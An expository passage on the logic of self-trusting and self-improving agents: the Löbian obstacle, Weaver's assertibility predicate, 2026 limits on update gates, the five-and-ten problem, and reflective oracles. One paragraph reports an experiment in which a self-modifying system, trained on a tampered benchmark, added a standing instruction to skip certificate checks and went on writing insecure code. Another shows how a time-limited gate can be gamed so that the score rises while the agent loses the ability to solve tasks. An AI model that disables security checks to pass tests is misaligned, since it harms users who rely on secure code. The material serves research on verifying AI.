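Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed another repair, in which each agent trusts a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add the soundness schema for the one before it. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the instances of the soundness schema for T₆ that the proof needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in this way. All the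 theories are consistent if ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal is.

Starting at a higher level delays the end of the chain of successors but doesn't prevent it. Even an agent whose theory combines all the finite levels must choose a particular one for its successor, which leaves only finitely many steps. The same is true of any starting level indexed by an ordinal, because no sequence of ordinals can descend forever.

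Fallenstein found a sequence of theories that avoids this limit. All their theorems are true, and each theory proves a restricted soundness schema for the *next* one, so the agents never run out of levels. The schema covers only claims of the form "every number n has a certain property", where a calculation can check the property for each n. "At every time n, the AI has not yet destroyed the world" has this form if the environment is computable. The procrastination argument cannot use the restricted schema directly, because "the button will get pressed at some time" does not have this form.

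An agent that maximises utility can still use such a sequence if it discounts the future so that the utility still available approaches zero over time. It then has to compare the total utility of a new action with that of a fallback action, each summed over an infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares replace this comparison with a claim about every pair of cut-off times: the utility of the new action up to the first cut-off, plus the most it could yield afterwards, is at least the utility of the fallback action up to the second. If the utilities and discount factors are computable, checking each pair takes only a finite calculation, so the claim has the permitted form. They consider this the more promising repair but still regard the problem as open. They also concede that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about its physical environment entirely in formal logic.

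The obstacle applies to the best-known design for a self-improving agent, the *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own program, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite increases expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it cannot verify a new machine that uses the same theory. The machine must also compare each rewrite with its fallback plan, which is to continue as a Gödel machine. It cannot rule out that its theory is inconsistent, in which case it could approve any rewrite and might by luck adopt the best possible policy, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is.

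### Weaver's assertibility

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) imagines a machine that may perform an action once it has proved a sentence A. Its assistant, which reasons in the same theory, reports that it has proved A. The machine then knows that A is provable, but without the soundness schema it cannot conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows that the check will succeed.

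The obvious remedy is to let "A is provable" license whatever A licenses, but Weaver gives two cases that this does not cover. First, the machine may prove that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on is provable, yet be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)". For example, Artemov's argument that PA proves its own consistency uses the series of claims that each number fails to code a contradiction. Second, the machine may prove "A is true or A is provable" but be unable to prove either half, even though each half would license the action. Deleting every "is provable" would cover these cases, but it can turn a theorem into a falsehood. PA proves "if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1", which would become "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

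Weaver therefore adds a new predicate, written □, for *assertibility*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not the justification is a proof in a particular formal system. The main axioms are:

- if A, then □A;
- if □(A → B) and □A, then □B;
- □(for every n, A(n)) if and only if, for every n, □A(n).

The theory has no axiom leading from □A back to A. Weaver distrusts that step because accepting it means accepting every justification at once, including justifications that use the step itself. The logic is intuitionistic, so the law of excluded middle is not available for sentences that contain □. With these restrictions, the theory refutes the sentence "this sentence is not assertible" and proves that its negation is assertible, but cannot derive a contradiction.

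Let S be a theory that extends PA, and let S□ be S with the assertibility axioms and an axiom stating that all the other axioms are assertible. S□ then proves:

for every sentence A, if S□ proves A, then □A.

The proof is an induction on the lines of a derivation, like the argument from a truth predicate to the consistency of ZFC. "Soundness" here means that whatever the system proves is assertible, not that it is true, so the proof does not violate Gödel's theorem. S□ proves that its own consistency is assertible, but without the missing axiom it cannot conclude from this that it is consistent.

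Weaver connects this with action by adding the *box rule*, under which □A licenses any action that A licenses. This resolves both difficult cases. If the machine proves that every instance A(n) is provable, it can infer that every instance is assertible, and therefore that the general claim is assertible too. If it proves "A is true or A is provable", it can infer □A from either half.

The box rule is a further tool that S□ does not justify. It lets the machine act as though A were true, even though the system does not permit the inference from □A to A. Weaver proves that if the axioms of S are true, S□ never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. So the rule is safe for arithmetical claims, assuming those axioms are true.

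The theory U, which is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", shows how much depends on that assumption. U□ is consistent, and it affirms its own soundness in the same sense as PA□. Weaver notes that U□ also proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, every sentence is then assertible, and the box rule would permit a machine that used U□ to do anything. An agent's ability to affirm its own soundness in Weaver's sense is therefore no evidence that its theory is good.

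Delegating actions is harder than trusting an assistant's theorems, because the first agent must approve every choice the second might make. Weaver's first suggestion is to let the second agent think but not act. The second suggestion allows a sequence of acting agents that all reason in the same system. The first agent acts only if it can prove that acting leads to □□...□(the goal is achieved), with κ₁ boxes. The second agent needs κ₂ boxes, the third κ₃, and so on without end, with each number one less than the number before it. Each agent can then approve the next, because the proof uses up one box. Ordinary natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so the κs must stand for non-standard numbers. Weaver thinks the problem, as usually posed, is unlikely to have a standard solution.

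This construction seems open to the procrastination paradox. Suppose the goal is for some agent to press a button, and each agent can either press it or activate the next agent. By Weaver's argument, the first agent is licensed to activate the second because the second will do only what it is licensed to do. The second can activate the third for the same reason, and so on. The button may therefore never get pressed, even though every agent follows the rules.

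### Relaxed axioms for belief

A version of Löb's theorem can apply even to an agent that doesn't reason with formal proofs. Logicians and game theorists often represent belief by a symbol B that obeys a few axioms. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that the usual axioms include counterparts of the derivability conditions. One of them is *positive introspection*: if the agent believes A, it believes that it believes A. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem holds for its beliefs, which means that whenever it believes "if I believe A, then A", it believes A.

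This conflicts with another standard axiom, that the agent never believes a contradiction:

1. Since the agent never believes a contradiction, the sentence "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true" holds trivially.
2. The agent believes everything that the logic proves, so it believes this sentence.
3. By Löb's theorem for belief, it believes the contradiction, which the axiom rules out.

Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection and also negative introspection, the principle that an agent who does not believe A believes that it does not. The second has to go because, with the other axioms, it would bring back the first. In their place, Ahrenbach considers two weaker axioms that connect belief with knowledge:

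- *Reasonable Belief*: if the agent believes A, it does not believe that it does not know A.
- *Supported Belief*: if the agent believes A, it does not know that it does not know A.

The second follows from the first because the agent believes everything it knows. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom that if an agent believes A, it also believes that it knows A, partly because this axiom would restore positive introspection and partly because a cautious agent should not take all its beliefs to be knowledge.

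These axioms block the derivation above, but the logic also assumes factivity (whatever the agent knows is true) and necessitation (the agent knows everything the logic proves). As in theories of truth and credence, these two principles are inconsistent together, here because of the sentence N, "the agent does not know N". Giving up introspection does not help, because the argument does not use it. Ahrenbach calls a logic "Löb-safe" if the conditions for Löb's theorem do not all hold where they would cause problems, but a Löb-safe logic can still be inconsistent for an agent that can form N.

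The manuscript has a placeholder for a second author's name and blank dates for receipt and acceptance, so it looks like an unreviewed draft. Its axioms describe one agent's beliefs at one time and would need additions to cover trust in a successor.

### Results from 2026

Several 2026 preprints, which did not have to pass peer review, prove limits on self-improvement that resemble the Löbian obstacle. In the most developed, *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) model an agent as a program with an automated *gate* that decides which updates to accept. They prove that a gate that always halts with an answer cannot be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting all of them).

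In the simplest version, a program succeeds if it eventually outputs 1. The current agent fails, and a proposed update runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because it either accepts an update that fails or rejects one that succeeds. A gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals fails for a similar reason, as does a gate that uses randomness and is allowed to err up to a third of the time. Moser and colleagues say that the mathematical methods are classical. They wrote the three main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This is good protection against errors in the derivations, but it does not show how well the model fits real systems.

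Moser and colleagues cite the Löbian obstacle as related work. Their impossibility theorem depends on updates that can consult the gate and do the opposite of what it predicts, so a gate might still handle every ordinary update correctly, whereas the Löbian obstacle arises even when the proposed successor is an exact copy of the agent. But they also prove that a sound gate that requires a proof of improvement, as a Gödel machine does, misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list all the updates that such a gate accepts, but no program can list all the genuine improvements, because this would require confirming that certain programs never output 1. Schmidhuber had already accepted a limit of this kind. According to *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), he wrote that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove.

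Other 2026 papers stay closer to the classical theorems. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) applies Löb's theorem to a growing sequence of theories and concludes that none of them can prove its own soundness schema in general. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct programs that can simulate and modify themselves. They prove that no general procedure decides whether a modification is an improvement, and that their programs are equivalent to Gödel machines in a certain sense. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with limited resources cannot in general certify that a successor has general intelligence, as the paper defines it. The argument does not rule out an agent that improves on particular tasks without such a certificate.

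Moser and colleagues show that the guarantees hold again if the gate runs each of finitely many proposals for a limited time, but they then apply only to the score within that time. Suppose an agent can solve all 20 tasks in a test, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes one task fast and another unsolvable. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 20 to 10. The gate accepted every update correctly by its own measure. No update refers to the gate, so removing self-reference would not prevent the decline. Occasional re-tests with a longer time limit would reveal the decline.

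Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, is more favourable to proof. Scrivens asks whether a gate can keep the total risk from all accepted updates finite while the expected number of good updates it accepts grows without limit. If safe and unsafe updates overlap statistically, a gate that classifies updates by their features cannot do this when the permitted risk per update shrinks at certain standard rates. Over a million updates with a total risk budget of 1, the best classifier could accept about 87 good ones, while a gate that verifies safety could accept about 500,000.

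The verifier proves that a model stays safe as long as its parameters remain within a certain distance of their present values. It doesn't need the soundness schema, because it never has to trust anything the successor will prove. The guarantee is correspondingly narrow. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) reports that all 18 of the tested classifiers failed, but also that the verifier's guarantee covers only a specified domain. For large language models, the guarantee also depends on estimated constants, and the safety test used ten prompts.

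### How existing systems accept changes

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions a 2012 attempt to build a Gödel machine. But the self-modifying systems built around language models accept changes based on test results. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes several. The Darwin Gödel Machine, despite its name, proves nothing about its rewrites. It modifies the code of a programming agent, scores the results on software problems and keeps an archive of versions. With the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its score on one set of problems rose from 20% to 50%. Another system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation that is hidden from the system.

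On one view, the Löbian obstacle is irrelevant in practice. A system that accepts a successor because it scored well never needs to prove that the successor's theorems are true, so Löb's theorem doesn't restrict it. The part that does most of the reasoning may not even change. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the reported version of the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves its underlying language models fixed. People outside the system can also approve updates using whatever theory they trust, and the theorems of Moser and colleagues do not apply to a gate that consults a human. An agent that reasons mathematically might not need proof either, since a logical inductor comes to trust its later credences approximately.

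Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use formal logic when they need very high confidence in some property of a future version's code, because logic is well suited to reasoning about programs, though poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world. They also expect similar problems to arise with other methods, and cite the probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox as an example.

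The first view seems right about present systems, whose limits do not come from Löb's theorem. But a system that relies on tests still needs a reason to believe that a good score predicts good behaviour later, and the score itself does not provide one. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separately requires that certain conditions hold before a successor's score is taken as evidence of improvement in use.

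*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Researchers gave a self-modifying system a tampered benchmark whose tasks used self-signed security certificates, which an ordinary check would reject. The system added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, even after the system had evolved further on a clean benchmark.

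## Agents that must predict themselves

An agent that approves a successor has to predict another reasoner. An *embedded agent*, which is part of the world it reasons about, also has to predict itself, because its future actions are among the facts about that world. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent avoids this problem by placing the agent outside the world.

### AIXI and its environments

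The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced this model, called AIXI, in 2000. In each round AIXI takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI chooses its action in four steps:

1. Consider every program that takes a series of actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Discard the programs that disagree with what has happened so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much.
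3. For each plan of how to respond to future observations, work out the weighted total of the rewards it would earn up to some final round.
4. Take the first action of the best plan.

The weights come from Solomonoff's prior, and each program is a complete model of a possible environment.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind *dualistic*. They compare them to Alexei, a man playing a video game, who is affected by the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Alexei can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. AIXI is in the same position. It is uncomputable, but every environment it considers is a program, so none of those environments contains AIXI or another agent that reasons the same way. AIXI is also larger than anything it models, because it has to work out what every possible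 environment would do.

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that environment, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and rules some out, but Emmy cannot store even one complete hypothesis that is true.

The laws of a large world may be short enough to write down, and a program can contain a description of its own code. But Emmy needs predictions as well as laws. To get them from a complete model, she would have to run the model, including the part that represents her running it.

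### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that predicts its own actions can also go wrong if it is certain what it will do. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it is already certain that it will take the $10, the probability of any result given that it takes the $5 is 0/0, which is undefined, so it cannot compare the two actions by conditionalising on them.

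*Embedded Agency* shows that an agent that relies on proofs can do worse. The agent knows its own program and looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
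2. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because a conditional with a false first part is true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's theory can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

An agent that searches long enough therefore takes the $5. More thinking would not correct the mistake, because S is true. The error is in the design, which treats a logical conditional as information about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

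### Knowing one's own code and one's own truthfulness

Logicians found a more general limit on self-knowledge by studying an idealised machine that lists everything it knows. The machine knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic and whatever follows from what it knows. It is also truthful, meaning that everything it knows is true. In the 1980s William Reinhardt showed that such a machine cannot know both that it is truthful and which program it is.

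Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Suppose that the machine is program e and knows both things.

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence A that PA proves equivalent to "program e never lists A".
2. The machine knows that it is program e, so it knows that K(A) holds exactly when e lists A. By step 1, that is exactly when A is false.
3. The machine can now reason: "If A is false, then I know A. But whatever I know is true, so A is true." This proves A.
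4. The machine knows every premise of this argument, so it knows A.
5. Then e lists A, so A is false. But the machine is truthful, so A is true.

The proof resembles the one about the sentence N, "the agent does not know N", which causes a problem for Ahrenbach's logic. Here, K applies to sentences, not to their code numbers, so the diagonal lemma does not directly produce N. A machine that knows its own code can express the same idea in pure arithmetic, as "program e never lists this sentence".

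Reinhardt thought that a weaker kind of self-knowledge might be possible. The two versions differ in the order of their parts:

- *Knowing which machine one is*: there is a program e such that I know that e lists exactly what I know.
- *Knowing that one is a machine*: I know that there is a program e that lists exactly what I know.

Reinhardt conjectured that a machine could know it is truthful and also have the second kind of knowledge. Timothy Carlson proved this in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000).

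In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that it is truthful. For each number n, there is a theory that contains PA, some rules about knowledge, and the claim "I know exactly what program n lists". A second program, computable from n, lists everything that follows from this theory. By a standard theorem about self-reference in programs, the two programs list the same sentences for some n. For that n, all the theory's axioms are true, including its claim about itself.

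| Does the machine know that it is truthful? | What does it know about its code? | Is this possible? | Who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Exactly which program it is | No | Reinhardt |
| Yes | That it is some program | Yes | Carlson |
| No | Exactly which program it is | Yes | Alexander |

A computer that can read its own source code is in the position described in the last row. For such a machine, "whatever I know is true" amounts to the soundness schema for its own program, which Löb's theorem prevents it from proving. The machine therefore relies on its own truthfulness without being able to endorse it.

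Several machines together can do slightly better than one. *Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) describes infinite families of true theories in which each theory includes a statement of every other theory's code and a statement that the theories below it in some ordering are true. These families resemble the chains of agents that each trust a successor with a weaker theory. No such family exists if the ordering contains an infinite descent and the theories include some basic facts about computable ordinals.

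These results also bear on an old argument that human minds are not machines. In the Gibbs Lecture, Gödel argued that either an idealised human mind can prove more mathematics than any machine, or some mathematical truths are beyond even that mind. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose claimed that Gödel's theorem establishes the first alternative. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) sets out a formal framework that seems to include every assumption they need. Gödel's either-or claim can be proved in this framework, but results by Reinhardt and Carlson show that the first alternative alone cannot. A machine could know that it reasons truthfully, but it could not also know which machine it is.

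### Systems that people trust

Two computer scientists recently applied a similar argument to AI systems. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that may answer "don't know". They use three definitions:

- The system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. A system that uses randomness must have no chance of making one.
- A group of people *trust* the system if they assume that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs, on tests or on a mistake.
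- The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

One proof shows that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. In the simplest case, the system A judges whether programs eventually stop, always gives an answer, and uses no randomness. Let G be a program that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G stops, G runs forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops immediately.

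1. If A answered that G stops, A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore does not give this answer.
2. So G stops.
3. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G stops, but A cannot say so.

A more complicated construction covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to give an answer. Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a loose form of calibration, which requires the system's stated probabilities to be within 0.25 of the true ones. For every such system that always finishes, some program provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but the system always abstains on it.

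The version with a time limit seems closest to practice. The program asks A whether the program will still be running after T steps. It stops if A says yes, and otherwise runs forever. People who trust A can see in a few lines that the program won't stop within T steps, because it stops only after A says it won't, and A is accurate. But if A said so in much less than T steps, the program would stop in time to make the answer false. A must therefore abstain or take nearly T steps, however large T is. A can answer correctly if it waits, so the result shows a delay rather than a permanent inability.

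Panigrahy and Sharan answer three objections. The first is that the results concern only specially constructed problems. They accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, but they compare their results to those of Gödel and Turing, which also identified limits through special cases. They add, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems may well come to make calls to themselves. The second objection is that developers could train a new system to handle G. This works for G, but the new system has its own version of G. The third is that human reasoning is also limited and error-prone. They reply that they claim only that humans can solve certain problems that such a system cannot, not that humans are superior overall.

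This reply is fair, but "human-level" is a misleading name for what the system lacks, because the proof does not depend on the people being human. A second AI system that assumed A was accurate could also conclude that G stops. The people's proof also assumes, without proof, that A is accurate. If they are wrong, G may run forever. A could prove the same conditional, "if A is accurate, then G stops", but could not use it, whereas the people can rely on A's accuracy because they are outside A.

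### Reflective oracles

All these arguments use a program that finds out what a reasoner predicts and then does the opposite. Ordinary competition has the same effect, as in the game of Matching Pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and otherwise the second wins. If both players are programs without randomness and each can perfectly predict the other, no pair of choices is possible, because the loser would have chosen differently. If each tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither ever finishes.

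Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, resolve the contradiction by using random answers. An *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions of a fixed kind for any program that consults it. Theirs takes a machine M, which is certain to finish eventually and return 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The question is whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may use randomness and may consult the oracle itself. An oracle is *reflective* if it follows these rules:

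- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A machine can ask an oracle whether the machine itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then return the opposite of the answer. If its probability of returning 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1 and the machine would always return 0. If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0 and the machine would always return 1. So the probability must be exactly 1/2. The oracle may then answer at random, and the probability is consistent if it answers 1 half the time. For a similar reason, the 2013 construction gave the sentence "my credence in H is below 1/2" a credence of exactly 1/2.

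Fallenstein and colleagues show that such an oracle exists for a finite set of questions by turning the questions into a game. The set must be closed, meaning that the machines in it consult the oracle only about questions in the set, and there must be a limit on how often they do so.

1. For each question about a machine M and a fraction p, there is a player who chooses 0 or 1. The probability that the player chooses 1 will be the probability that the oracle answers 1.
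2. Choosing 0 pays p. Choosing 1 pays, on average, the probability that M returns 1 when the players' choices supply the oracle's answers.
3. A machine may ask the same question several times and must get independent answers. Extra players therefore copy each main player. Each copy has an opponent who profits if the copy chooses 1 more or less often than the main player does.
4. By a theorem of the mathematician John Nash, every finite game has a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.
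5. In equilibrium, a main player chooses 1 if M's probability of returning 1 is above p, chooses 0 if it is below p, and may mix the two if it equals p. These are the rules for a reflective oracle.

The game for the contradictory machine has three players: a main player, a copy and the copy's opponent. If the copy chooses 1 with probability x, the main player gets 1 − x on average for choosing 1 and 1/2 for choosing 0. The only equilibrium has x = 1/2. A more general theorem gives an oracle that is reflective for all questions at once.

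### Agents that can consider agents like themselves

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating the world. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that works out the utility of each action in a sample world and then returns 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2.

The agent asks the oracle whether this machine returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and takes the action the oracle gives as its answer. If action 1 has an expected utility of 0.6 and action 0 has 0.8, the machine returns 1 with probability 0.4, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes action 0.

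The world in this calculation can contain other agents that consult the same oracle. These agents are an ordinary part of the world program, so the agent doesn't need a separate list of players. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that several such agents always play a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, each plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle.

This removes one obstacle to realizability. AIXI cannot consider a world that contains AIXI, but an agent with a reflective oracle belongs to the same class of machines as the worlds it considers. But the construction does not solve the five-and-ten problem, because it assumes the agent already has a program that gives the consequences of each action.

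In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) build a theory of embedded agents on these oracles. Each agent has credences about *universes*, which include both the agent and its surroundings. It therefore predicts its own actions along with its observations, and what it learns about either can change its beliefs about the other. The agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities if realizability holds, a condition Meulemans and colleagues call a *grain of truth*. They first assume this condition and study what follows, then use reflective oracles and a prior like Solomonoff's to construct agents that satisfy it while still considering every computable universe. These agents can correctly predict other agents that are predicting them.

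Predicting themselves affects how agents cooperate. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the players are identical copies of one AI agent. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by its effects, and it recommends defecting because neither copy's choice affects the other's. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by what one should expect to happen given that it is taken, and it recommends cooperating because if one copy cooperates, the other will too. Agents that treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents follow the second theory. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior that favours short programs leads agents to expect such similarities, because a universe in which two agents share much of their code takes less code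 to describe.

Meulemans and colleagues conclude that this kind of cooperation is rational for embedded agents, but the theorems alone do not settle whether it is. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues also use reflective oracles, but they follow causal decision theory and would defect against a copy of themselves. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their own agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent acts well by its own beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes, since it never sees their results.

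### The cost of the oracle

Reflective oracles do not fully close the gap, because no program can give the answers of an oracle that is reflective for all questions. Suppose that some program could, with or without randomness. Then one could build the following machine M:

1. M examines the program's code and works out, to within 0.1, the probability that the program answers 1 when asked whether M returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2.
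2. If the estimate is 1/2 or more, M returns 0. Otherwise, M returns 1.

If M returns 0, the program should never answer 1, but does so with probability at least 0.4. If M returns 1, the program should always answer 1, but does so with probability at most 0.6. Either way, the program breaks the rules. A machine that only consults the oracle cannot do this, because it receives individual random answers, not their exact probabilities.

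So the theory endorses an ideal agent that can include itself among its hypotheses only if the world contains a device that no computer can replace. If the real world is computable, it contains no such agents.

For a finite set of questions of the kind in the existence proof, a computer can find suitable answers by solving the game. To set up the payoffs, it has to run every machine in the set on every possible series of answers. If it were in the set itself, it would have to run itself and would never finish. The computer is therefore outside the group of machines it predicts, as AIXI is outside its environments.

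Another option is to approximate the oracle. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracle is *computable in the limit*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses about the odds of each answer that converge to the right values. The program cannot in general bound the error in its current guesses. If it could, it could compute the odds to any precision and so imitate the oracle, which the argument about M rules out. An embedded agent with a deadline must act on its current guess, and the proof that the ideal agent predicts well does not cover decisions based on guesses that have not yet converged. A logical inductor's guarantees also concern only the long run, but it can compute the credences they describe.
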